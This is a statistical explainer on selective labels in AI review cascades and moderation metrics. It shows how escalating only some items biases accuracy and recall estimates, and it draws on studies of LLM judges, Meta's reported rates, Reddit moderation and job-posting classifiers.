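Many automated judges give a probability with each verdict, which a cascade can use as a measure of confidence. The cascade accepts verdicts whose probability is above a threshold and escalates the rest, whether the verdict was "faulty" or "sound".

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 verdicts, and experts review the 2,300 with low confidence and correct every error they find.

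| Verdicts | Number | Judge's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, accepted | 7,700 | 308 | 4% |
| Unsure, reviewed by experts | 2,300 | 690 | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 998 | 10% |

The judge's accuracy is only 70% on the reviewed items, but its true accuracy is about 90%. The reviewed figure is lower because the cascade selected the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

The cascade's true accuracy is 96.9%, since the 308 confident errors remain. If the platform counts every accepted verdict as correct unless someone objects, and no one does, it will report 100%. If the threshold were much lower, so that experts saw only the 1,000 least confident verdicts and corrected 400 errors, true accuracy would fall to 94.0%, but the platform would still report 100%.

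Unlike flag-based escalation, confidence-based escalation sends experts some cleared items, so they find some of the judge's misses. The naive sensitivity can then be too high or too low. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 items are faulty and the judge flags 1,500 of those, for a true sensitivity of 75%. It clears the other 500, 300 with low confidence and 200 with high confidence, so experts see only the 300. If 600 of its correct flags also have low confidence, the naive sensitivity is 600 ÷ 900, or 67%. If 1,200 of them do, it is 1,200 ÷ 1,500, or 80%.

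In confidence-based escalation, the judge's recorded confidence alone determines which items experts check, so the labels are missing at random, but that isn't enough to correct the bias exactly. To get exact estimates, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also assumes strict overlap, which means that every kind of case must have some chance of receiving a label. Verdicts above the threshold have none. Applying the 30% error rate to all 10,000 verdicts would give 3,000 errors, three times too many. The team could instead plot the error rate against confidence below the threshold and extend the line, but it would have no data to show whether the trend continues above the threshold.

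### Two studies of judge cascades

Two recent studies tested cascades that start with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. TypeSafe AI released Jev in early access in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026).

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the second tier, which cost 277 times as much per verdict as Jev. They ran both models on 4,850 judgments from three public benchmarks. Some judgments involved choosing the better of two answers, and others involved deciding whether evidence supported an answer. If Jev's highest probability was at least 0.9, its verdict stood. Otherwise GPT-6 judged the item without seeing Jev's verdict. The cascade escalated 23% of items. It was right on 90.2% of all items, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6 alone, and cost about a third as much.

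| | Items | Jev correct | GPT-6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's verdict accepted | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Escalated to GPT-6 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |

These figures are close to those in the invented example. Someone with labels for only the escalated items would have estimated Jev's accuracy at 68%, but it was about 88% overall. The accepted verdicts included about 200 errors that nobody would have seen in a deployed cascade. GPT-6 was also wrong on a quarter of the escalated items, so it was a poor substitute for a gold standard.

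Li and colleagues got the 23% by trying many thresholds on data they had already labelled, and it doesn't carry over to other tasks. In a test with the threshold fixed in advance, the cascade escalated 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs of answers and scored 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6. They also ran it live on 570 pairs from two sets on which Jev was weak. It matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% but escalated 74% of the pairs.

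Jev's confidence was also less reliable on some kinds of item. When the worse answer was written more elaborately, 7.9% of Jev's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was written more elaborately. On general prose with no reference text, Jev agreed with only 53.5% of human labels, although its average confidence was 0.91, and its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones. A cascade would accept many of these verdicts, and nearly half of the accepted verdicts would be wrong.

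### When the second judge makes the same mistakes

A platform might look for errors in accepted verdicts by asking another model to check them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that this would work. The paper compares Jev with inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgments, each scoring a text on one criterion. The judgments came from nine human-labelled datasets, seven of which mostly used graded scales.

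Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors on which Jev was most confident from each of those seven sets, 84 in total. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 of them (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. To see how much of this was coincidence, they measured how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and the same correct label. By that measure, independent errors would have produced about 50% agreement. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95% of Jev's errors. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, the inexpensive models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%.

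In the data from Li and colleagues, Jev gave 2,332 verdicts with a confidence of 1, and about 50 of them were wrong by the benchmark labels. GPT-6 and Jev were both right or both wrong on all but two of these items. If the platform had audited Jev by treating GPT-6's verdicts as the truth, it would have estimated Jev's accuracy on these items at 99.9% instead of 97.8%.

Some of these shared errors are probably mistakes in the labels. A member of Li's team re-examined part of the data and found that the evidence didn't support the labels for 24 of the 26 evidence questions that both models had supposedly got wrong. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, human raters had disagreed about 62 of the 72 confident errors that had several ratings. The true rate of shared errors may therefore be lower than 96%, but Rao and Callison-Burch note that disagreement among raters can't explain the repeated errors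 on items where the raters were unanimous.

Shared errors also limit a cascade's accuracy. A cascade is more accurate than its second judge alone only if the first judge gets more of the unescalated items right than the second would have. Rao and Callison-Burch found few unescalated items that the first judge got right and the second would have got wrong. With the inexpensive models as the second tier, the best Jev cascade beat the best single judge by only 2.7 percentage points, even when they chose the threshold on the same data they used to score it. Li and colleagues report a similar limit with GPT-5.6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, which scored 91.1% alone and 91.2% as the second tier behind Jev. Both studies suggest that the main benefit of these cascades is lower cost.

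Neither team reports a tie to TypeSafe. Li and colleagues had funding from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and free credits from OpenAI, which makes the model they used as the second tier. Rao and Callison-Burch had US government funding and say they have no incentives from TypeSafe, Perplexity or their competitors.

Both teams had a label for every item, including those Jev was confident about, so they could count the errors in accepted verdicts and calculate the accuracy of the whole cascade. Li and colleagues also needed such labels to choose a threshold. They recommend labelling about 100 items from the new task and running both judges on all of them.

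If a deployed cascade keeps only its experts' corrections, the team can estimate the effect of lowering the escalation threshold but not of raising it. With a threshold of 0.9, the team has labels only for verdicts with confidence below 0.9. It can calculate how many errors it would let through by lowering the threshold to 0.8, but not how many more it would catch by raising it to 0.95. If it does lower the threshold, it will also stop getting labels for verdicts between 0.8 and 0.9.

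### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). It occurs whenever an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of bail. If a judge denies bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) lists other examples from research on medical testing, hiring, credit, financial auditing and content moderation.

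In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem as a student, while working for a company that made small loans. The company's data recorded repayment only for loans that human officers had approved. If an AI system advised against one of those loans, he could check whether the borrower had defaulted, but if it advised approving a loan that an officer had refused, he had no outcome to check.

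In a review cascade, the same asymmetry favours the judge already in use. Suppose the platform with 1,000 faulty items tests a new judge on the 1,026 items that its experts have reviewed. The new judge would catch 850 of the 1,000 faults, including 600 of the 630 that the experts confirmed. On the reviewed items, its sensitivity is 600 ÷ 630, or 95%, while the old judge's is 100%. The true sensitivities are 85% for the new judge and 70% for the old one. No new judge can have a higher sensitivity than the old one on these data, because the old judge's flags determined which items the experts reviewed. To see the improvement, the platform would have to send experts the items that only the new judge flags.

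D'Amour reviews work by Ben-Michael and colleagues on how much investigators can learn without those extra labels. They show that data from a decision system in use can put limits on how much better or worse an untested AI system would be, but can't determine the exact difference. In the lending example, the gap between the limits grows with the number of applicants the officers refused but the AI would accept. For the new judge, the uncertainty comes from the items it flags but no expert has read.

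Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in how lenient decision-makers are. Suppose one loan officer approves 90% of applicants and another approves 80%, and the company assigns applicants to them at random. Researchers take the loans that the lenient officer approved and have an algorithm reject the riskiest until 80% of that officer's applicants remain approved. They know whether each remaining borrower repaid, so they can compare the algorithm's default rate with the stricter officer's. They don't have to guess whether the people the lenient officer refused would have repaid.

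*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same kind of variation to train models, since a case that one decision-maker leaves unlabelled might have received a label from another. A platform could also use this variation to compare its crowd workers. Suppose the platform assigns flagged items at random, and half of the workers escalate more readily than the rest. Experts confirm 343 faults among the items that this half escalates and 287 among those from the other half. Each half should have received about 350 faulty items, so the workers who escalate less readily probably missed about 56 more. But this comparison can't reveal any of the 300 faults that the judge cleared, because no crowd worker saw them.

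In some fields, even an expert can't supply the missing label. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether doctors ever observe the outcome. For the uncertain cases, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. Missing labels are much easier to get in a review cascade, because an expert can usually still read an item that the judge cleared.

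### Retraining a judge on escalated items

Experts' corrections look like ideal training data, and a platform may use them to improve its judge. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* explains why this can go wrong. If *X* is the content of an item, *Y* = 1 if it is faulty and *S* = 1 if someone escalated it, then the platform wants the judge to estimate

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*).

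A judge trained only on escalated items instead estimates

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *S* = 1).

In the flag-based example, 61% of the expert-reviewed items are faulty, compared with 1% of all items, so a judge trained on the reviewed items could greatly overestimate the chance that an ordinary item is faulty. In the confidence-based example, the training data would contain none of the 308 confident errors, so retraining would give the judge no direct evidence about them.

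Retraining can also reverse the relationship the model is supposed to learn. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied this in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Doctors can confirm the diagnosis only with an angiogram, which requires catheterisation. Some forms of the disease change the ECG, but others can leave it normal.

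A patient with a normal ECG will usually have a catheterisation only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe symptoms or an abnormal blood test. Among patients who have the catheterisation, a normal ECG can therefore be a sign of disease. A model trained on these patients' ECGs alone has no data on the symptoms or blood test, so it learns to associate the normal ECG itself with disease.

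Schubert and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation in which 70% of disease leaves no trace on the ECG. Of the patients with this hidden disease, 90% have another worrying sign, compared with 10% of everyone else. Doctors test 90% of patients with the sign. Among those without it, the testing rate rises from 5% for the most normal ECGs to 90% for the most abnormal.

Among patients with the most normal ECG, doctors therefore test 81.5% of those with hidden disease and 13.5% of the others. The ratio, about 6, multiplies the odds of hidden disease among tested patients, as Zhou's λ does. This raises the rate of hidden disease from 32% in everyone to 74% among tested patients. For the most abnormal ECG the ratio is 1, so testing doesn't change the rate. Adding the disease that does show on the ECG gives these total risks:

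| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 35% | 56% |
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would rank the most normal ECG as higher risk than the most abnormal one. That ranking is backwards for untested patients, and in the simulation such a model had an AUC of 0.38 among them, which is worse than chance.

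The researchers then trained three ECG models on real emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation. The models learned to predict whether a patient would receive a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. Among catheterised patients, their AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. For patients who had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test, the outcome was major cardiac events within 30 days. The AUCs in this group were between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher predicted risk tended to have fewer events.

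Selective testing may not explain the whole reversal, because the two groups had different outcomes. A cardiac event can have causes other than a missed coronary syndrome, and doctors may have decided against catheterisation for some patients who were too ill for it. Those patients could have had abnormal ECGs and a high risk of dying.

A second experiment partly addresses this concern by testing several models against the same outcome. Schubert and colleagues trained each model to detect a different form of the disease in Chinese patients who had all had an angiogram, then evaluated the models on the untested emergency patients. Models for three kinds of heart attack had AUCs between 0.680 and 0.709. A model for unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it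 scored highest. However, this model's AUC for cardiac events was already 0.402 among catheterised patients, so applying it to untested patients does not fully explain the reversed ranking. The results fit the proposed mechanism well, but the simulation demonstrates it more cleanly.

The same thing could happen in a review cascade if crowd workers see information that the judge doesn't. Suppose the judge reads only the text of a post, while crowd workers also see the account's history. They escalate blatant posts because of the text, but mildly worded ones only if the account looks suspicious, so most of the mildly worded posts that reach an expert are fraudulent. A judge retrained on the experts' verdicts could learn that mild wording is a sign of fraud and start flagging harmless posts.

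This distortion doesn't occur if the judge's score alone decides which posts experts see and the retrained judge has the same information. A mildly worded post with a given score is then equally likely to be faulty whether or not anyone escalated it. The retrained judge may still predict badly at scores where the cascade never escalated anything.

If crowd workers use extra information, weighting the training data helps only if the platform has recorded that information. In another version of the simulation, Schubert and colleagues weighted tested patients to resemble the untested ones. The AUC stayed at 0.378 when they estimated the chance of testing from the ECG alone, but rose to 0.638 when they used the true chances, which also depended on the other worrying sign. Training only on disease that the ECG can show gave the same AUC of 0.638, but this requires labels that distinguish the two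 kinds of disease.

A platform might try to avoid selection by training on all 100,000 items and labelling as sound every item that experts hadn't confirmed as bad. The 370 misses would then enter the training data with the wrong label. If many of them came from one scheme that the judge doesn't detect, retraining could make the judge more confident in clearing posts from that scheme. A cascade that escalates only low-confidence verdicts would be even less likely to send those posts to an expert.

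## Reported accuracy of AI-assisted review systems

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a "proactive rate" for several kinds of content that break its rules. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) gives the formula:

proactive rate = items Meta acted on before any user reported them ÷ all items Meta acted on.

For hate speech, the rate was 23.6% when Meta began publishing it and over 97% by October 2021. The denominator contains only content that Meta acted on, so the rate does not measure recall. It excludes hateful posts that the software cleared and nobody reported, as well as those that users reported but reviewers wrongly left up.

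The proactive rate is therefore a kind of naive sensitivity. The software is the index test, and its misses count only if a user reports them and Meta acts on the report. Suppose people publish 10,000 hateful posts in a month. The software finds 970, and users' reports lead reviewers to remove another 30. The proactive rate is 97%, although 9,000 hateful posts stay up and the software catches fewer than one in ten. If Meta spent less time on users' reports and removed 10 of those posts instead of 30, the rate would rise to 99% with no change in the software.

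Something similar seems to have happened at Facebook. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* republished the opening of an October 2021 Wall Street Journal report that drew on leaked internal documents. The documents showed that in about 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes made Facebook's AI look more successful in the company's public statistics.

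Meta acknowledges that its proactive rate can fall if user reporting improves, and that it doesn't reflect how many violations the company missed. The company's rule for crediting users also tends to raise the rate, because violating posts that a reviewer finds on a reported Facebook page count as proactive finds unless someone also reported them individually.

### The internal estimates

The leaked documents included estimates with a very different denominator. In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that Facebook's automated systems removed posts responsible for 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. He thought getting beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term would be very difficult without a major change in strategy. In March 2021, another team estimated the figure at 3–5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

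Ranking Digital Rights (2021), which examines whether technology companies' practices match their policies, compared the 3–5% with the 95% proactive rate that Facebook had claimed for 2020. Both figures could be correct, because the first is a share of all hate speech and the second is a share of what Facebook removed. However, Ranking Digital Rights describes the 95% as a share of the posts that Facebook's systems identified as hate speech, which isn't Meta's formula.

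The internal estimates don't quite measure recall either, because they count views instead of posts. Software that deletes a post within seconds stops it from collecting views, so the share of hateful posts removed could be higher than the share of views. The estimates also cover only automated removals, not those made by reviewers.

Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president of integrity, replied to the reporting that month in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021). He objected to judging the company by removals alone. Facebook deleted posts automatically only when its software was very confident, because a lower threshold would also catch posts that described or condemned hate speech. It showed less certain cases to fewer people instead. The objection is reasonable, since a post that hardly anyone sees probably does less harm, although the Journal noted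 that the accounts behind those posts went unpunished. Rosen agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and wanted people to judge Facebook by prevalence.

### What prevalence measures

Prevalence is the share of content views that are views of violating content. Meta estimates it by sampling content that people saw and having reviewers label it. The sample includes posts that the software cleared, so prevalence, unlike the proactive rate, reflects violations that the software missed. Rosen put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000, and said it had fallen by almost half in three quarters.

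A low prevalence of hate speech doesn't imply high recall, because prevalence doesn't include the views that removed posts would have drawn. At a prevalence of 0.05%, 50 of every 100,000 views are of hate speech. If the posts that Facebook removed would have drawn another 950 views, removals prevented 95% of hate speech views, but if they would have drawn only 2, removals prevented 4%. Prevalence can also fall because people post less hate speech or because Facebook shows it to fewer users.

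Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a platform could calculate recall from prevalence and its number of removals. They speculate that large platforms already do this internally. An outsider can't do it from Meta's reports, which count removals in pieces of content but measure prevalence in views.

If a violation occurs in only 0.05% of views, a simple random sample would need about 192,000 labelled views to estimate its prevalence to within 20% of the true value, according to the formula that Wei and colleagues use.

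The result also depends on the reviewers who label the content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes this to changes in reviewer training and workflow, so the apparent increase may reflect a change in the gold standard rather than in what people saw.

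In the same March 2026 update, Meta announced that it was starting to use AI tools to help measure prevalence. This could make larger samples practical. But if the tools miss the same posts as the moderation software, much as other language models repeated Jev's confident errors, the measured prevalence will be too low.

### Meta's newer precision figures

Meta now also publishes "enforcement precision", the percentage of its removals that were correct. It introduced the measure in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Social Media Today quoted early figures of more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026, the averages were around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

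Meta presents enforcement precision as a measure of over-enforcement, and it suits that purpose. The company has also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in a quarter. Dividing mistakes by all content instead of by removals makes the error rate sound far better than one wrong removal in ten.

| Measure | Denominator | Recent figure | Counts violations that Meta left up? |
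|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | Content Meta acted on | 92% of scam ads removed in 2025 | No |
| Enforcement precision | Content Meta removed | About 91% on Facebook | No |
| Wrongful removals | All content produced | Less than 0.1% | No |
| Prevalence | All content views | 0.15–0.16% for violent and graphic content on Facebook | Yes |

None of these measures is recall, and precision could improve because Meta is catching less. In January 2025, the company announced steps to allow more speech and has since used its automated systems more selectively. Social Media Today observes that a company removing far less content will make fewer mistakes. Raising the PSA cutoff had the same effect.

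The article also notes that Meta's proactive rate for bullying and harassment had fallen by 20% over three quarters, and concludes that users were seeing more bullying and harassment. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the proactive rate, which would also fall if reviewers acted on more of the bullying that users reported.

### Accuracy under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to publish reports on their content moderation. Most must report at least once a year, and those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months. Under Article 15(1)(e), the reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the platforms' automated tools.

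Wei and colleagues argue that this is too vague, because the Act doesn't define accuracy, specify whose judgement counts as the truth, or say which content a platform should test. When they wrote, the European Commission's draft templates asked only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate", so a platform could choose whichever measure made it look best.

A filter can classify most comments correctly and still miss most of the toxic ones. A crude filter that removes comments containing any of ten keywords was tested on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of which human raters had labelled toxic. It classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly, but its recall was only 33% and its precision 58%.

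Wei and colleagues think platforms should report precision and recall separately because the two correspond to different rights in EU law. Each wrongful removal interferes with someone's freedom of expression, and each miss can leave discriminatory content online. They also recognise that platforms have a right to conduct business, so the cost of measuring recall shouldn't be excessive.

The wording of Article 15(1)(e) does not require a platform to report recall. A company could check 1,000 posts that its software had removed, find that 950 were removed correctly, and report an accuracy of 95% and an error rate of 5%, both of which would describe precision. To interpret an accuracy rate in one of these reports, a reader needs to know whether the checked sample included posts that the software had left up.

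### Recall on Reddit in December 2022

To show that outsiders could estimate recall, Wei and colleagues studied how often moderators removed personal attacks from six Reddit forums. They collected up to 100,000 comments from each forum. A language model trained on attacks from a different forum scored the visible comments, and the researchers divided these into eight equal groups by score. They labelled 50 comments from each group, or 400 per forum.

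The researchers didn't have the text of all the removed comments, so they assumed that every one was a personal attack. The recall figures are therefore upper bounds.

| Forum | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Recall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.2% |
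| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.6% |

The high recall figure for r/legaladvice may be unreliable because its moderators also remove many off-topic comments. If only a fifth of the removals were personal attacks, recall would be about 50%. Recall on r/politics was low even though the assumption gave the highest possible estimate.

The published confidence intervals look far too narrow. For r/politics, the interval for recall runs from 9.2% to 10.7%, but the researchers found only 28 attacks among their 400 labelled comments. Treating those comments as a simple random sample gives a range of roughly 7% to 14%. Sampling by score narrows the range, but not enough to explain the difference. The researchers' own calculations imply that estimating the share of attacks on r/politics to within 20% would take 1,033 labels, yet their recall interval is within about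 8% with only 400 labels. Recall on r/politics was very low under either interval.

These figures cover Reddit in one month of 2022 and combine removals by people and by software. They also depend on the researchers' definition of a personal attack. Some of the "misses" may be comments that a moderator read and decided to allow.

### Checking what the models excluded in TensorBound

Researchers now use language models to decide which documents a person should read, and some also check documents the model rejected. In *TensorBound*, Li, Sha and Chen (2026) searched public bug reports for "binding failures", in which the software that runs AI models loses or confuses the connection between a tensor (an array of numbers) and its memory or operations.

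One study started with 7,509 records, made up of 6,816 GitHub bug reports and 693 entries from a public list of security vulnerabilities. Every record went through two separate model reviews, and a third resolved disagreements. The models excluded 6,729 records and passed on 780. Further review, in which people checked every proposed removal, reduced the 780 to 264. Two people then independently confirmed that all 264 described binding failures.

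Li, Sha and Chen report a precision of 100% (264 out of 264) for the final list, after six steps of further review. The precision of the models' first selection was 34% (264 out of 780).

To estimate what the models had missed, two people independently read a random sample of 600 excluded records without seeing the models' verdicts. They found 4 binding failures, which scales up to about 45 among all 6,729 exclusions. The estimated recall is therefore 264 ÷ (264 + 45), or 85%.

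The 95% confidence interval for the number of misses is 14 to 111, which gives a recall between 70% and 95%. The researchers drew the 600 records in three batches of 200, which contained 0, 3 and 1 misses. Recall estimated from each batch alone would have been 100%, 72% and 89%.

Li, Sha and Chen decided in advance that the filter would pass if they could show that at least 95% of its exclusions were correct. It passed easily, with 596 of the 600 sampled exclusions correct. But this criterion tests negative predictive value, which is high for almost any filter when the target is rare. The filter would still have passed with 21 misses in the sample, which would have implied about 235 misses in total and a recall of only 53%.

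The 85% recall applies to the models' first pass over the records the researchers had collected, and the search for those records covered only some kinds of fault. For the AI library PyTorch, for example, it included reports labelled as silent errors, in which the software gives a wrong result without warning, but not crash reports without that label. The researchers haven't released the list of sampled records or the reviewers' individual verdicts, so nobody else can check the four misses.

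### How misses distorted a pay gap on LinkedIn

A model's misses can bias conclusions drawn from its labels even when those labels are highly precise. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, studied this with 35,618 American job postings from LinkedIn that listed a salary. Qwen, a small language model, classified each job as fully remote or not from its title and description. Employers had also marked some postings as remote in a separate field, which was not in the model's input.

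| Employer's field | Flagged as remote by the model | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 2,150 | 2,637 | 4,787 |
| Not remote | 300 | 30,531 | 30,831 |
| Total | 2,450 | 33,168 | 35,618 |

By this standard, the model's precision was 88% and its recall 45%. But employers don't always fill in the field correctly, so Farahat audited 650 postings, both flagged and unflagged. A person and a second language model read them without seeing the first model's label or the salary, and a written rule settled their disagreements. Farahat had originally read 200 of the postings with salaries visible and seemed more inclined to call well-paid jobs remote, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.

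Most of the model's apparent false positives (86%) were remote according to their text, and its actual precision was about 95%. Its recall was still poor. The audit estimated that 12.7% to 14.1% of jobs were remote, depending on how one classifies postings that don't mention working arrangements, which implies that the model caught only about half of the remote jobs.

Farahat then used the labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay than comparable on-site jobs. The model's labels gave a difference of about 9%, compared with about 15% after the audit corrected them. Misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias, with a 90% interval of 58% to 99% from the first 350 audited postings. Auditing the other 300 barely changed this result.

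The 91% is the share of the error in the pay gap that came from misses, not the share of the model's mistakes that were misses. Misses had such a large effect partly because the remote jobs the model missed paid about 8% more than those it found in similar types of work. The model tended to identify short postings that announced remote work at the top, but it often missed longer ones that mentioned it once near the end. These longer postings tended to be for better-paid jobs.

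A further experiment used all 35,618 postings and treated the employer's field as correct. It compared the pay gap calculated from the model's labels with the gap after removing one kind of error.

| Labels used | Apparent extra pay for remote jobs |
|---|---|
| Employer's field | 16.2% |
| Model's labels | 9.0% |
| Model's labels, false positives corrected | 8.0% |
| Model's labels, misses corrected | 16.5% |
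| Same number of misses, chosen at random | 13.7% |

Correcting the misses removed almost all of the bias, while correcting the false positives made the estimate slightly worse. About two-thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest came from how many it missed.

This experiment is stronger evidence of the bias than the audit's corrected pay gap, whose 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 21% includes the uncorrected 9%. Whether misses cause most of the bias depends on the model. When Farahat added a rule that treated a posting as remote if its location was only "United States", recall measured against the employer's field rose to 72%. The misses' estimated share of the bias fell to about half, with an interval too wide to show which kind of error mattered more.

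### A classifier checked only on its flags

Farahat contrasts this audit with an earlier study by Battaglia and colleagues, who used a trained classifier to label 16,315 job postings from San Diego as remote or not. To check it, they drew 1,000 postings at random but read only the 26 that the classifier had labeled remote. Nine of those weren't remote, so the precision was 65%. Because they didn't read the other 974, they couldn't estimate recall.

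Christensen and colleagues later reanalysed the data by assuming that the classifier had made as many misses as false positives, and then twice as many. With 17 true positives in the sample, recall would be 65% under the first assumption (9 misses) and 49% under the second (18 misses).

When Farahat ran the same classifier on the LinkedIn postings, it produced about 2,500 false negatives and 2,700 false positives, which is consistent with the first assumption, but its recall was only 49%. The LinkedIn result doesn't establish what happened in San Diego, because the jobs were different and the classifier's training data counted some hybrid jobs as remote. Battaglia and colleagues had already drawn a random sample, so they could have estimated recall directly by reading the remaining 974 postings.

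## Correcting accuracy estimates for AI review cascades

A platform can correct the accuracy figures for a review cascade much as investigators correct those for a medical test, but it must correct them at every point where items leave without an expert's check. The 100,000-item cascade has two such points. The judge cleared 97,320 items, 300 of them faulty, and the crowd workers cleared another 1,654, 70 of them faulty.

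Suppose the platform now sends experts a random 1% of the items that the judge cleared and a random 10% of those that the crowd workers cleared. On average, the experts would find the following:

| Where the item left the cascade | Items | Read by experts | Faults found | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the judge | 97,320 | 973 | 3 | 300 |
| Cleared by crowd workers | 1,654 | 165 | 7 | 70 |
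| Reached the experts | 1,026 | 1,026 | 630 | 630 |

Scaling up each exit separately, which is a Begg–Greenes correction with one group per exit, gives the correct sensitivity for the whole cascade, 630 ÷ 1,000, or 63%. The same estimates also give the correct sensitivities for the judge (70%) and the crowd workers (90%).

If the platform pooled the two samples, it would overestimate its misses. The pooled sample has 10 faults in 1,138 items, and applying that rate to all 98,974 cleared items would give 870 misses and a sensitivity of 42%. That rate is too high because the pooled sample overrepresents items cleared by crowd workers, among which faults are much more common.

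Most of the uncertainty comes from the items the judge cleared, because each fault found in the sample of those items stands for 100. The next table shows how the estimate changes with the number of faults in that sample. The intervals treat the crowd workers' 70 misses as known.

| Faults found among the 973 | Estimated misses by the judge | Cascade's sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
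| 0 | 0 | 90% | 59% to 90% |
| 1 | 100 | 79% | 50% to 90% |
| 3 | 300 | 63% | 40% to 83% |
| 6 | 600 | 48% | 31% to 68% |

The judge missed 300 faults, but by chance about one sample in five will contain at most one of them, and about one in 12 will contain six or more. Reading 5% of the items that the judge cleared (4,866 items) would narrow the interval to about 53–73%, but that is nearly five times as many items as the cascade normally sends to its experts. The platform could instead combine several months of smaller samples, as long as neither the judge nor the kinds of fault change much.

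### Recording each item's chance of review

A platform's software can select items for review at random and record each item's probability of selection. If experts review every selected item, the labels are missing at random by design, and inverse probability weighting can use the recorded probabilities.

The chance that an item gets expert review can depend on any data the software has, such as the judge's score or the language of the post, but it has to be above zero for every item. A cascade that escalates low-confidence verdicts could meet this condition by also sending experts a random 1% of the high-confidence ones.

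Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this kind of sampling on GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits by revealing whether randomly chosen answers in each group were correct. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the labels matched its share of the answers. It was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of labels, because the groups differed greatly in size. The model's confidence didn't have to be accurate, because they used it only to form the groups.

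The missing-at-random assumption fails when people choose what to review. Suppose users complain about 200 of the items that the judge cleared, and experts find that 60 of these are faulty. The other 97,120 cleared items contain 240 faults, and experts who read a random 1% of those items find two or three. If the platform treats all the reviewed items as one random sample, it will estimate about 5,200 misses by the judge and a sensitivity of 11%. It should count the 60 faults from complaints once each, because experts read every item that drew a complaint, and multiply only the faults found in the random sample by 100. That gives 60 + 240 = 300 misses on average. Posts that experts pick by hand should also be counted separately from the random sample.

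Random sampling also doesn't protect against the experts' own errors. If experts wrongly called one sound item in 200 faulty, they would report about five false faults in the 1% sample as well as the three real ones. The platform would then estimate about 785 misses by the judge instead of 300. A second expert could re-read the few items that the first called faulty. This would remove most of the false faults with little extra work, but it wouldn't recover any faults that the first expert overlooked.

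### An audit of accepted medical claims

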